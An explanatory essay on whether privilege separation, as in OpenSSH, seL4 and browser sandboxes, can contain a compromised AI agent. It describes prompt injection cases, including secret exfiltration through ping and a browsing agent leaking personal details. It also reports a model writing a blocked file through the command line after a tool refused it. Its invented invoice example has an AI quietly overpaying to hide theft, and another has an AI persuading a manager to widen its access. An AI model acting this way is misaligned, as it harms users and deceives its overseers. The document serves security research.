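# Can privilege separation contain a compromised AI model?

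## What privilege separation is and what it promises

Privilege separation is a way of building a program so that an attacker who takes over one part of it gains little. The programmer splits the program in two. The larger part deals with the outside world and has access to almost nothing of value. A small trusted part has the valuable access and carries out a short list of requests. Security engineers have used the method for more than twenty years, mostly against ordinary software bugs. A newer question is whether it also works when the exposed part is an AI model that reasons and plans. This matters in practice because such models now handle people's mail and files.

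Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to summarise their new email. One message, from a stranger, contains an innocent enquiry followed by an instruction for any AI system that reads it to find the most recent password-reset email and forward it to an address the stranger gives. The assistant can read the whole mailbox, which it needs to do to write the summary, and it can send mail because the user also has it answer routine enquiries. If the model follows the instruction, the attacker gets the password-reset email without having to break into anything, because the assistant had permission for every step. This example is invented, but *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) includes the extraction of data through Microsoft Copilot among eleven real-world attacks on AI systems that use tools.

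Whether a split like the one described above could have contained the damage depends on how the split works in the software that made it well known, and on what "contained" means.

### How OpenSSH divides its privileges

OpenSSH is a free program for logging in to a remote computer. Its server must process data from anyone on the internet before it has identified them, and it needs superuser privileges, which amount to full control of the machine, for as long as it runs. According to *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003), the server cannot simply give up those privileges early. It has to use its private host key, which proves the server's identity, whenever a session renews its encryption keys, and it has to open new terminals on request. In the older design, one programming error in the code that handled network data could therefore give an attacker full control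 of the machine.

Their redesign gives every incoming connection two processes, that is, two running programs whose memory the operating system keeps apart. One is the monitor. It keeps the superuser privileges and leaves all network traffic to the other process, an unprivileged child that the monitor starts. Before the child accepts any data from the connection, it gives up its access. It moves into an empty directory that it cannot leave and where it cannot create files, and it switches to a user identity that nothing else on the machine uses. What remains is a channel to the monitor, over which the child can send these requests:

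| Request from the child | When the monitor accepts it | What the monitor returns |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters for the key exchange | At the start, once | Suitable numbers from a file the child cannot open |
| Signature on the key exchange | At the start, once | The signature, never the private key |
| Look-up of a user name | After the key exchange, once | Whether that user may log in |
| Check of a password or public key | After the look-up | Success or failure |
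| A new terminal | After login | An open handle to the terminal |
| Renewal of the encryption keys | After login | New parameters and a new signature |

The monitor tracks the login's progress and accepts only the requests that belong to the current stage. If the child sends anything else, the monitor terminates.

Much of the protection comes from having the monitor make the decisions. The child passes along a password, and the monitor checks it. An attacker who controls the child cannot simply declare the login a success, because only the monitor can create a process with the user's privileges. When a login succeeds, the child exports its state and exits, and the monitor starts a new process under the user's identity. That process has only the user's own access to files.

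Provos and colleagues tested the design against known flaws in OpenSSH. An integer overflow in a function that processed network packets had given superuser control to anyone who could connect. In the new design that function runs in the child, so the attacker gains control of a process with no privileges. The same is true of flaws in the challenge-response login code and in zlib, an outside compression library whose flaw no audit of OpenSSH's own source could have found. Two other flaws, in the code for channels and Kerberos tickets, required the attacker to log in first. Under the split, an attacker who exploits them gets only the rights of the user they logged in as. Some of these flaws were found only after the programmers had built the split, which makes them better evidence than a list drawn up with hindsight.

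To separate privileges, the programmers changed only about 950 of 44,000 lines and added about 3,000. The average time for a compressed login barely rose, from 0.775 to 0.777 seconds. Afterwards, roughly two thirds of the code, including outside libraries, ran without privileges. Provos and colleagues estimated from this that two thirds of future programming errors would give an attacker no extra privilege. They stated that this assumes errors are spread fairly evenly through the code.

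A flaw in the other third, the privileged code, can still give an attacker full control. In July 2024 the security firm Qualys published an advisory on the security site Openwall (2024) about an OpenSSH flaw that gave a remote attacker superuser control without logging in. The flaw was in the privileged code, where no sandbox applied, so privilege separation could not contain it. A safeguard from a 2006 fix had blocked the attack for years, until someone removed it by accident. The developers have since continued to reduce the code exposed to attack. OpenSSH 10.0 moved the login code into a separate program with its own memory, and OpenSSH 10.5, in August 2026, moved checks earlier so that less code runs on a stranger's data before login.

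### The principles behind the split

OpenSSH applies the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and user should have only the access their job requires. It is the best known of the eight design principles for protecting information in shared computers that Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Saltzer and Schroeder argued that limiting access reduces the damage when something goes wrong and leaves fewer programs to investigate when someone misuses an access right. OpenSSH follows the principle by giving its unprivileged child process almost no access.

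Several of the other principles describe the monitor. Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. Under fail-safe defaults, the system refuses whatever no rule allows, which is how the monitor's table of requests works. Economy of mechanism means keeping the protection mechanism small and simple enough for people to inspect line by line. Open design means not relying on the mechanism being secret. Least common mechanism means limiting the machinery that many users share, because information can leak through it. Psychological acceptability requires controls that match how users think about protection, because users will otherwise set them wrongly.

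Despite the similar name, Saltzer and Schroeder's "separation of privilege" is different from OpenSSH's privilege separation. Their principle is that a lock should need two keys held by different parties, as a bank's safe-deposit box does. An email assistant that could send a message only after its user clicked "approve" would be a two-key system.

Saltzer and Schroeder also discussed a problem close to that of the email assistant, which they called the borrowed program. A company buys a sorting program from an outside supplier. The program has to read the company's data to be useful, but without a complete audit, nobody can be sure that it does not make an illicit copy. Their remedy was confinement, which means letting the program have the data but stopping it from passing anything on. They thought even this was very difficult on a shared machine, and perhaps impossible, since a program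 can signal to outsiders by subtle means such as varying how heavily it uses memory. An email assistant is harder to confine because, unlike a sorting program, it needs to send information to other people.

Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force, described the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what it may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, every access must go through it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Honeywell's GCOS III, an operating system of the day, had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, which was too many to meet the last requirement. Anderson was concerned with malicious users who already had legitimate accounts. A reference monitor limits such users to what the list allows, but it does not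 check why they want access. Even a flawless one would therefore let the password-reset email through if the list said that the assistant may send mail.

The trusted computing base (TCB) is everything that has to work correctly for the guarantee to hold. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as all the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. For OpenSSH, that includes the monitor, the operating system and the cryptography, and Provos and colleagues explicitly assume the last two are sound. The AI case is less settled. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, places the operating system, the sandbox, the policy and the reference monitor inside the trusted base and the model outside it. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that many existing systems trust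 the model instead. If a developer's only protection is to have trained the model never to do a certain thing, the guarantee depends on the model, and even if the model behaves correctly 99 per cent of the time, an attacker can look for the remaining one per cent.

### Agents and prompt injection

An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by repeatedly calling tools, such as an email search, a web browser or a command line. The user states the task in ordinary language, and the model picks a tool. Software around the model runs the tool and returns the result, and the model picks the next step. An agent asked to find mentions of an event in recent emails and save a summary might search the mailbox, open a few messages and write a file, without anyone having programmed that sequence in advance. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) calls an agent "a subject that writes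 its own program". This is the main difference from OpenSSH, whose developers could list every privileged operation a login would ever need. Least privilege assumes such a list exists, but an agent's needs depend on a plan that does not yet exist when the user grants access.

Prompt injection is text, in material that a model reads, that makes the model follow an outsider's instructions. It works because a language model receives the user's request and a stranger's email as one stream of text, and nothing in that stream reliably marks which parts are instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses a case in which an instruction hidden in a code file led Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to read secret keys from a settings file. The agent then ran ping, a routine command for testing a network connection, with the secrets in the address it looked up, and the look-up carried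 them to the attacker's server. Claude Code asked for human approval before many commands that could send data out, but not before ping. Older security work uses the term "confused deputy" for a program that an outsider tricks into using its own access in this way.

Developers cannot solve this by making models ignore every instruction they come across, because agents need some of them, such as those in a tool's manual. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent that is asked to summarise an entry in a project's issue tracker, finds that it depends on another entry, and sensibly summarises both. This differs from an attack in where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. Current agents cannot reliably tell where an instruction came from.

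### How a model comes to be compromised

For the purposes of containment, a model is compromised when its proposed actions no longer serve its user. Injected instructions can cause this, but so can a mistake, such as deleting the wrong folder or writing to the wrong person. Someone can also tamper with the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, to plant a backdoor that stays idle until a certain trigger appears. Even without an outside attacker, training can leave a model misaligned, meaning that it has aims its developers did not intend.

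The policy allows or blocks each request regardless of what caused it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* builds its argument on this. It argues that the system's guarantees should hold whatever the model is like, and that a forbidden action does not count as a security violation if the system stops it in time.

Away from the enforcement point, the cause of the compromise matters a good deal. Injected instructions arrive in outside text, so it helps to keep that text away from the model that holds the tools, and some agent designs copy OpenSSH's split for this reason. This split does not address a backdoor whose trigger can arrive in the user's own request, or a misaligned aim, because the model brings both into every session. Having one copy of a model supervise another doesn't help much either, because the two share every weight. OpenSSH's monitor is safe from most of the child's bugs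 because it runs different code, and far less of it. Plain error is the mildest case in one respect, because a model that is merely mistaken is not looking for gaps in the rules, while a misaligned model or an attacker working through injected text may be.

### Three things "contain" can mean

People who say that a system contained a compromise may have any of three claims in mind.

- Confined access: nothing happened outside the permissions that the compromised part had.
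- Tolerable harm: the worst that the part could do inside those permissions, its residual harm, is something the owner can live with.
- Reliable result: the user can still trust what the task produced.

None of these ensures the next. An agent can do serious damage while staying within its permissions, and an agent too restricted to do much damage can still return a false answer.

Privilege separation in OpenSSH confines access only if the trusted parts work, which they did not in the 2024 flaw. The policy must also be right. This is a modest concern for OpenSSH, because its policy is a short table that its developers wrote for one job, but a large one for agents. However well a system enforces a policy, showing that the policy captures what the user meant is an unsolved research problem, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*.

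OpenSSH aims to keep the harm from a compromised child process tolerable, and it gets close by leaving the child with very few privileges. An attacker who controls the child can still open connections to other machines on the local network, some of which may trust the server's address. The attacker can also collect information about the system or try to exhaust its memory and processor time. The permitted requests also let the attacker use each new connection to check whether one user name is valid and obtain one signature. Provos and colleagues say that ideally an attacker would achieve nothing beyond denying service to himself, but they concede that least privilege leaves an attacker with whatever privileges the program needs to do its work. This limitation matters little in OpenSSH because the child needs hardly any privileges before login.

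Privilege separation does not promise reliable results from a compromised process, and OpenSSH does not need them. Each connection has its own child process, so an attacker who captures one controls the process serving that attacker, and no one else has to read its output. The only output other people depend on is the decision about who may log in, and the monitor makes that decision by checking the password or key itself. The situation is similar after login, when the process exposed to attack has only the rights of the user attacking it.

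The email assistant is in the opposite position because the attacker is a stranger, while the subverted process handles the victim's mail and reports to the victim. Confined access could work perfectly and the password-reset email would still go out, because the assistant is allowed to send mail. A stricter policy might let the assistant write only to people already in the user's address book, which would prevent this theft and reduce the harm, perhaps to a level the user would accept. But the summary would be no more trustworthy. A model under the stranger's influence could still leave out the bank's fraud warning, or give the wrong account number for an invoice, without sending any request that a monitor would have reason to refuse. A monitor can't check the summary the way OpenSSH's monitor checks a password, because there is no stored record of what a correct summary would say.

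## The view that a model is one more untrusted process

Many security researchers regard the email assistant as a new case of an old problem. Operating systems have run untrusted programs for decades without first finding out what each program does, and these researchers think an AI model should be treated the same way. They promise that certain actions will not happen, whatever the model outputs, but they do not promise that the assistant's summary will be correct.

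*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* is the fullest statement of the position. It accepts that training models to resist attack reduces the number of attacks that succeed, but rejects relying on the model as the only barrier. Researchers tried for years to make image-recognition models robust, but attackers repeatedly got past their defences, and the same has happened with language models. Using a second model to guard the first does not remove the problem, because attackers can craft inputs that defeat both. Christodorescu and colleagues compare a trained safeguard to the mark that stops a processor from running data as a program, and find it hard to see how anyone could build a secure system on such a mark if it worked only some of the time.

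### No assumptions about the model

The paper's threat model includes an attacker who controls some of what the agent reads, such as web pages, documents or tool output, and who needs no access to the model's internals. The paper assumes nothing about the model, not even that it is free of backdoors or misaligned aims.

Security then depends on the controls around the model. A user, administrator or developer sets the policy, and nothing the agent reads can make it more permissive. A reference monitor checks each request to read a file, run a command, use the network or save something for later sessions. The monitor may consist of several parts, such as a proxy for network traffic and a gateway for tools, as long as together they check every relevant action. The paper also requires the monitor to safely handle any request from the model, just as an operating system's kernel, the core that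 controls the hardware, must safely handle any request from a hostile program.

This goes further than some earlier work. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles*, also started from Saltzer and Schroeder, but they assumed that the user's own agent was benign and that the danger came from outside services. In their design, a permanent agent keeps the user's personal profile and stays away from those services. A new, disposable agent handles each task with only the data it needs. This is a sensible defence against injected instructions, but it would not help much against a misaligned model, because the permanent agent is also a language model and holds the whole profile.

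In *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Odersky, Zhao and colleagues (2026) allow for a model that cooperates fully with the attacker, rather than assuming it is benign. In their system, the agent writes a short Scala program instead of calling tools directly, and a compiler checks the program before it runs. The program can reach files or the network only through capabilities, unforgeable references that each name a resource and grant access to it. Secret documents arrive in a sealed wrapper. The program may apply a function to the contents only if that function holds no capabilities, and the result comes back sealed. If the agent writes code that would copy a secret into an ordinary file, the compiler rejects it.

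The compiler's check holds for every input the program might receive. It requires trust in the compiler, the library of permitted operations, the software that runs the program and, if the user wants one, a local model that processes the secret text. Odersky and colleagues say that hostile text can still influence the agent, but their system stops the agent from acting outside its capabilities. In one of their examples, an agent compares confidential contracts and a sealed-off model summarises the changes. A hostile clause in a contract could not make the agent send the contracts to a stranger, but it might still distort the summary.

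### Why a cleverer program gets no extra permissions

The central argument concerns what an operating system's guarantee covers. A confined program can affect things outside its own memory only by asking the kernel. The kernel considers which program is asking, what it wants and what the policy allows, not how the program arrived at the request. If the kernel works correctly, the guarantee therefore has this form:

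*For every program, and for every sequence of requests it could make, the effects stay within what the policy allows that program.*

The argument depends on the words "for every program", which cover buggy programs, deliberate malware and programs that nobody has written yet. A model that proposes actions produces one more sequence of requests. A more intelligent model may produce a different sequence, but the guarantee covers that one too. An agent that has no permission to write to a file does not gain it when its reasoning improves.

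Testing a model's behaviour gives a different kind of assurance, because good results show only that the model behaved well on the tested inputs, and an attacker can look for others. The paper adds that explicit policies improve predictably. If an administrator removes a permission and the monitor keeps working, everything already forbidden stays forbidden. Retraining a model offers no such assurance, since a change that fixes one kind of bad behaviour may bring back another.

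The argument is sound, but it covers only permissions. A more intelligent model may do more harm with the actions it is allowed. It may also be better at finding a flaw in the kernel, and the guarantee does not cover a kernel that fails to work as intended.

### The seL4 proof

Researchers have proved this kind of guarantee for seL4, a microkernel, which is a kernel that provides only a few basic services, such as memory management, access control and passing messages between programs. Sewell, Winwood and colleagues (2011) proved in *seL4 Enforces Integrity* that it enforces limits on what programs can change, and a computer checked every step of the proof.

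Their policy is a diagram of the system. Each component has a label, and arrows between labels show the access one component has to another, such as reading, writing or sending messages. Suppose a component makes a request to the kernel. Call the state of the system before the request *s* and the state afterwards *s′*. The two main theorems are then roughly as follows:

- Integrity: every difference between *s* and *s′* is a change that the policy allows that component to make.
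- Authority confinement: if the access rights in *s* lie within the policy, so do the access rights in *s′*.

Integrity holds for a request only if the access rights are within the policy when the request begins, and authority confinement ensures that they still are when the next one begins. Sewell and colleagues also proved that integrity is transitive: if the changes from a first state to a second and from the second to a third are both acceptable, so is the change from the first to the third. The limit on a single request therefore extends to a sequence of requests of any length.

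The proof involves no analysis of the component's own code. In Sewell and colleagues' example, a device connects one terminal to either of two networks with different levels of secrecy. The part that routes the traffic is a complete Linux system with millions of lines of code, far too many to verify. The theorem still limits what that part can change, and it would also apply if the untrusted part contained an AI model.

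The theorem has conditions, which the left-hand column below paraphrases. The right-hand column extends them to agents, which Sewell and colleagues did not discuss.

| The proof assumes that | For an agent, this would mean that |
|---|---|
| Access rights lie within the policy at the start | Someone sets up the agent's permissions correctly before it runs |
| The component does not fully control any other component | The agent cannot reconfigure its monitor or take over another program |
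| Components that can pass each other access rights count as one | Agents that share access rights need a joint limit |
| The policy applies to the component now making the request | The system knows which agent each request comes from |
| The kernel's internal data are in order, as an earlier proof showed for seL4 | The agent's monitor needs a correctness proof of its own |

The theorem also does not cover disclosures, such as the theft of the password-reset email, because integrity concerns only changes. Sewell and colleagues left confidentiality to later work, and Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, in *seL4* (2013), later proved that the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code control the flow of information. The theorem does not cover trusted components either. In the network example, the small program that decides which network to connect has enough access to break the rules, so somebody has to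 verify its code separately. Finally, a component may make any change to anything that carries its own label. If a policy puts a user's whole mailbox under the agent's label, the agent can empty it without violating integrity.

Proofs like this take a lot of work, though less than one might expect. This one took about ten person-months, on top of an earlier proof that the kernel's code was correct. The seL4 result shows that such a guarantee is possible, but most people run their agents on general-purpose systems such as Linux, whose kernels have no comparable proof.

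### Eleven attacks and five principles

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also examines eleven attacks on real agents, including Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and the coding agent Devin, and identifies which of five security principles each agent violated. According to its summary table, all eleven attacks involved insecure information flow. Six involved a violation of least privilege, three incomplete mediation, two a trusted part that the attacker could tamper with, and two a failure to allow for human error. The written descriptions differ slightly from the table, attributing a least-privilege violation to a seventh attack.

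In five of the eleven attacks, according to the table, the agent's permissions were not the problem. One of these targeted Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. A user asked it to look into an issue on the software site GitHub, and text planted there led it to a page the attacker controlled. The agent then copied personal details from another site, where the user was logged in, and entered them on the attacker's page. A browsing agent has to be able to open pages, read them and type, so taking those permissions away would have stopped the attack but also made the agent useless.

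A rule against sending details from the user's account page to an unknown site would have helped. Information-flow control enforces such rules by labelling data according to its source and secrecy, and restricting where it may go. OpenSSH's split mainly limits access, so by this count a similar split would address about half of the attacks. Stopping the others requires controlling what happens to data after the agent has legitimately read it.

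Language models make information-flow control difficult. A model combines everything it reads, and nobody can yet reliably tell which inputs affected a given output, so the safe assumption is that the output carries all their labels. After a few steps, almost everything carries every label, and the rules either block useful work or become meaningless. Odersky and colleagues avoid some of this problem by keeping secret text away from the main model.

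The figure of eleven out of eleven needs some care. Insecure information flow, as the paper uses the term, includes an agent accepting instructions from an unknown source, which happens in every prompt injection. The researchers also selected the cases and judged afterwards which defences would have helped, but did not rebuild the products with those defences and repeat the attacks.

### Protections that today's agents lack

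In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) checked current agents for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from standard operating-systems textbooks. Only 11 worked much as they do in an operating system. Sixty-five were missing, including resource limits and activity logs that the agent cannot alter. Twenty-six were weaker because they depended on the model's cooperation or on a check that the agent could get around. The remaining 14 worked differently from the originals.

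Most of these verdicts come from reading documentation and analysing designs. Li and colleagues also tested 25 of the mechanisms in thirteen experiments on three coding agents: Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. The results matched the analysis for 16 mechanisms and made it more precise for seven. The analysis had judged the other two missing, but the experiments showed that they were present in a weakened form.

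Gemini CLI's file-writing tool blocks writes outside the project folder, but its command-line tool does not. In an experiment with a real model, the model wrote the forbidden file through the command line in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had blocked it. The check was outside the model, as the systems view recommends, but it covered only one of two routes to the same file. In all 45 runs of another experiment, helper agents had the same write access as the agent that started them, although least privilege would have given them only the access their tasks required.

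The number 65 is not a count of security holes, because the textbook list includes conveniences such as debuggers. The list also describes protections inside the agent, so a strong sandbox around the whole agent would not change the number.

In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) treat the model as an untrusted user of an operating system and the software around it as the kernel. In May 2026 they tried 16 attacks on OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer, and on three related agents. They counted an attack as successful if it worked within three attempts.

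| Agent | Design | Succeeded | Failed | Did not apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a sandbox | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| IronClaw | Rewritten for security | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | Minimal code | 7 | 8 | 1 |

Five of the attacks tested sandboxing, for example by trying to steal credentials or overwrite the agent's code. All five worked on OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default. None worked on Nanobot with its sandbox turned on, and one each worked on IronClaw and NemoClaw. All four agents used the same language model, so the difference came from the software around it. This is good evidence that the old techniques still work where developers apply them, although the agents differ in other ways.

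Two attacks succeeded against every agent. One extracted another user's data, and the other made the agent send messages to people the attacker chose. Pirch and colleagues found no protection in place against either. *AgentKernel* (2026) proposes to close such gaps by replacing separate guardrails with a single mandatory layer between the agent and its models, tools and the outside world.

### What the position concedes

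*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* does not try to prevent deception or false statements by models, and it sets aside broader questions of existential risk. As with OpenSSH, its guarantees depend on the trusted parts. Agents have already escaped their confinement in practice, and the paper attributes this to incomplete use of the principles rather than a fault in them. That may well be right, but almost any escape could be explained this way. The practical question is whether developers can apply the principles completely and still have a useful agent. The paper acknowledges that this is difficult, especially when containment depends on large, general-purpose services.

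Its most important concession is that a correctly enforced policy can still be the wrong one. Suppose a company allows an agent to read a confidential project folder and post to an internal chat channel, forgetting that outside contractors can read the channel. If the agent posts a summary of the folder, the contractors get the information even though the monitor checked every action and enforced every rule correctly. The seL4 proof would not help, because it takes the policy as given and guarantees only that the component stays within it.

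As a remedy, the paper proposes software that translates a user's instructions into formal rules and verifies that the two agree. Existing translators typically use a language model and do not validate its output. So even if the monitor is small, simple and entirely separate from the agent's model, the rules it enforces still depend on a model translating the instructions correctly.

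## The view that misuse of legitimate access defeats the analogy

Solving the translation problem would make the monitor enforce exactly the rules the user had in mind. Some researchers think a compromised agent could still do serious harm, because those rules must permit the actions that make up its job. They compare the model to a dishonest employee instead of a hostile program. An operating system can keep a hostile program away from a company's money, but the employee who pays the company's bills needs access to it.

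### The argument in four steps

The case draws on points from several researchers and runs as follows.

1. Useful work needs real access. The email assistant, for one, has to read mail and send it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds a contrast with phone apps, although it defends the systems view. An Android app does a fixed set of tasks, so its developer can choose the permissions in advance and the user can approve them at installation. An agent has no fixed set, because its user can give it a new task at any time.

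2. A general reasoner can find many harmful uses for that access. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticOS*, point out that an operating system's basic operations, such as opening a file or connecting to another computer, are neutral taken singly, but that a process with enough of them can go far beyond the user's task. In their example, a user asks an agent to organise a project's experimental results and write a summary. On an ordinary system the agent also gets general abilities to read files, use the network and start other programs, and an attacker can combine these to find sensitive data and send it out. A sandbox does not prevent this if every step is legal. Whether any check on single steps could do so is a question that researchers have studied mathematically.

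3. It can choose uses that look normal. Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, compare AI systems with human insiders, people who exploit the access an organisation has trusted them with. Capable insiders hide what they do, and organisations then mistake the absence of evidence for a sign that nothing is wrong. An AI insider might be even harder to catch, they suggest, partly because its training data may include every known insider case. An attacker who hijacks an ordinary program can be just as careful, but has to supply the judgement from outside. A compromised model can adapt to each situation without hearing from an attacker again.

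4. People and programs act on its output, so its authority exceeds its permissions. Permission is what a part may do directly, and authority is everything it can bring about, including through others. A programming agent may have permission only to propose changes, but once a reviewer accepts a change, the new code runs with whatever access the finished product has. Martin and Mercer give the example of an AI system that persuades a manager to expand its access by claiming that it cannot do its job otherwise. The monitor would then be enforcing a new policy that an authorised person had approved.

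Almost any useful agent, whatever its ability, needs access and produces output that others rely on. How many harmful uses a model finds, and how well it hides them, depends on its ability and on how much the task leaves to its judgement.

### Models compared with human insiders

In *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explains why companies need different security for outsiders and insiders. A company such as Facebook protects itself from its users with automatic rules. Its software should never show a user a stranger's private messages, whatever the user types into a post. Fixed rules work here because users need only a few kinds of access. The company's engineers need much more, sometimes including direct access to machines that hold users' data, so the company has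 people check on them. A second engineer approves a sensitive command, or a reviewer reads new code before it runs with access to private data.

The operating-system guarantee is the kind of protection that companies use against their users. Shlegeris thinks that AI models doing engineering work inside AI companies will need the access that engineers have, and that security staff at those companies often fail to anticipate this, picturing the models behind a small, locked-down interface instead. There may also be as many models as users, which makes it hard for people to review everything the models do. And while a company can dismiss an engineer it catches probing its defences, dismissal has little effect on a model that runs in a hundred copies. Shlegeris is not sure, however, that models will need such wide access, and if they don't, much of the argument no longer applies.

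Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) apply the official American definitions of insider risk to models in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*. These definitions require authorised access and a damaging action, but not intent to harm, so a model can qualify even if its motives are unknown. One of their human cases is Terry Childs, a network engineer who had legitimate administrator access to San Francisco's fibre-optic network and denied others control over parts of it. They conclude that the risk from models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people.

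That goes too far. A company can run a huge number of automated tests on a model before giving it any access, as Martin and Mercer note, and it cannot do that with a job applicant. But a model that misbehaves in an artificial test may not do so at work, as Pistillo and colleagues concede, though they cite occasional cases from actual use. A model may also behave well in tests and badly afterwards. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) defines an agentic insider threat as a model that behaves correctly under evaluation, so its claim that no test before deployment can detect one is true by definition. The definition does not show how common such models are.

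Evidence about human insiders supports the point about access better than the point about skill. The U.S. Secret Service's *Secret Service and CERT Coordination Center Release Comprehensive Report* (2004) summarises 23 cases in American banking and finance between 1996 and 2002. The insiders used simple, legitimate commands in 87 per cent of the cases and were authorised users with active accounts in 78 per cent. The full text of the research, *Insider Threat Study* by Randazzo, Keeney and colleagues, describes two credit union employees whose job included updating credit reports. For money, they removed bad entries and added fictitious good ones.

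A reference monitor would have had no reason to stop these insiders. Most of the 23 incidents were not technically sophisticated, and many of the insiders had little or no technical expertise, so legitimate access was evidently enough without much skill. However, the study could only include insiders who were caught, so it may be missing the most skilful ones.

### An invented example: the agent that pays invoices

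Cleverness matters more when one considers how long misuse can last. In this invented example, a company lets an agent pay 20 invoices a day of up to 5,000 euros each. The monitor enforces both limits perfectly, so at most 20 × 5,000 = 100,000 euros can leave the account in a day. Here are two ways in which a compromised agent might steal:

| Method | Stolen per day | Days until someone notices | Total loss |
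|---|---|---|---|
| Pay 20 false invoices at the limit | 100,000 euros | 1 | 100,000 euros |
| Overpay genuine invoices slightly | 2,000 euros | 200 | 400,000 euros |

The total loss is the daily amount multiplied by the number of days. Permissions cap only the daily amount, while the number of days depends on how well the agent hides the theft. The quiet method takes 2 per cent of the daily cap, exceeds the crude theft's total after 50 days and eventually costs four times as much. If the genuine invoices average 2,500 euros, the agent needs to add only 100 euros to each.

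Tightening the limit does not help much. A limit of 4,000 euros an invoice reduces the largest possible theft in one day to 80,000 euros, but the agent can still add 100 euros to invoices of 2,500 while the guarantee holds. The stolen 400,000 euros is well within the 20 million euros of payments that the original rules permit over 200 days.

The 200 days are an assumption, but not an excessive one. A typical workplace fraud lasts 12 months before anyone detects it, according to *Reporte a las Naciones 2026* (2026), a study by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners. Billing schemes, which include false and inflated invoices, had a median loss of 90,000 dollars. *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, a summary by the accounting firm Porte Brown, gives a median loss of 40,000 dollars for frauds caught within six months and 1.12 million for those that lasted more than five years.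 People committed these frauds, so the figures are only weak evidence of how well a model would hide one. But 43 per cent of the cases came to light through tips, and a company that replaces its accounts clerks with an agent may have fewer people to notice anything odd.

A defender of the systems view would reply that the company needs a better policy. The monitor could compare each invoice with a purchase order that somebody else approved, and block any payment above the approved amount. That would stop the extra 100 euros. It would help less if the agent also negotiated prices or confirmed deliveries, because the agent would then write the records that the monitor relies on.

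### Bernstein's criticism of least privilege

The problem is older than AI agents. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician and cryptographer, wrote the mail server qmail in the 1990s because he was tired of security holes in its main competitor, Sendmail. In 1997 he offered $500 to the first person to publish a security hole in qmail, and ten years later, by his account, nobody had found one. Yet in *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, Bernstein (2007) did not credit this to how he had divided the program's privileges, and he had come to think the principle of least privilege was "fundamentally wrong".

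His main example is a helper program in the Netscape browser that looked up the network addresses of websites. Researchers had confined it so that it couldn't read the user's disk. An attacker who exploited a bug later found in a software library the helper used still couldn't read the disk, but could give the browser false addresses and so take over the user's web connections. Programmers therefore still had to fix bugs in the helper after it was confined.

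Bernstein calls code "untrusted" only if it cannot violate the user's security requirements, whatever it does. A program that decompresses pictures can meet this standard if a sandbox lets it do nothing except read one picture and write out another. An attacker who takes control of it with a malicious file can decide what the resulting picture looks like, but could have done that anyway by sending a different picture. Similarly, OpenSSH's exposed process comes close to the standard because each process serves a single connection.

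The standard is much harder to meet once a program handles data from several sources, and Bernstein's own mail server, qmail, fails it. He had stressed in its documentation that an intruder who took over several of its less privileged parts still could not take over the machine. He later pointed out that an intruder who controlled the part for outgoing mail could steal and corrupt everyone's outgoing messages, which he called a disaster in its own right. The operating system's protections did not help, because that part's job was to handle those messages.

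By this standard, a model that summarises a single email and has no tools is like the picture converter, because the sender could have changed the summary by writing a different email. A model that summarises a whole inbox is like the Netscape helper, because one sender's message can change what the user learns about everyone else's messages. The user is therefore trusting the model, even if the designers place it outside the trusted computing base. Bernstein's remedy for code that users have to trust was to write less of it and remove its bugs, which nobody can do for the billions of learned numbers in a language model.

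His standard is severe, though. He measured progress by whether security holes disappear, and he accepted that restricting privileges might reduce the damage from some of them. An owner who only wants the damage to be tolerable has good reason to value that reduction, as the OpenSSH bugs showed.

### What the browser sandbox left exposed

Web browsers had the same problem on a much larger scale. Around 2008, browser makers began to display web pages in separate renderer processes with few privileges, controlled by a more privileged browser process, to stop malicious pages from installing software on the user's computer. Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov (2019) explain in *Site Isolation* that this was no longer enough because people had come to keep much of their private data on websites, and the sandbox protected only the computer.

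A renderer process often held pages from several sites. A malicious page could embed another site in a frame, or open it in a pop-up window, and both pages would load into the same process. If the attacker exploited a bug in the renderer, they could read anything in its memory, including the other site's page. They could also lie to the browser process to get another site's cookies or saved passwords, because the browser process relied on checks inside the renderer to keep sites apart. From 2018, attacks such as Spectre could read that memory without any bug in the browser, by exploiting the way processors run instructions early that they may not need.

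Google's engineers responded with Site Isolation, which moved the boundary so that each renderer process handles pages from only one site. A frame from another site runs in its own process. The browser process tracks which site each renderer belongs to, refuses requests for other sites' data, and filters out most of the sensitive responses before they reach the wrong renderer.

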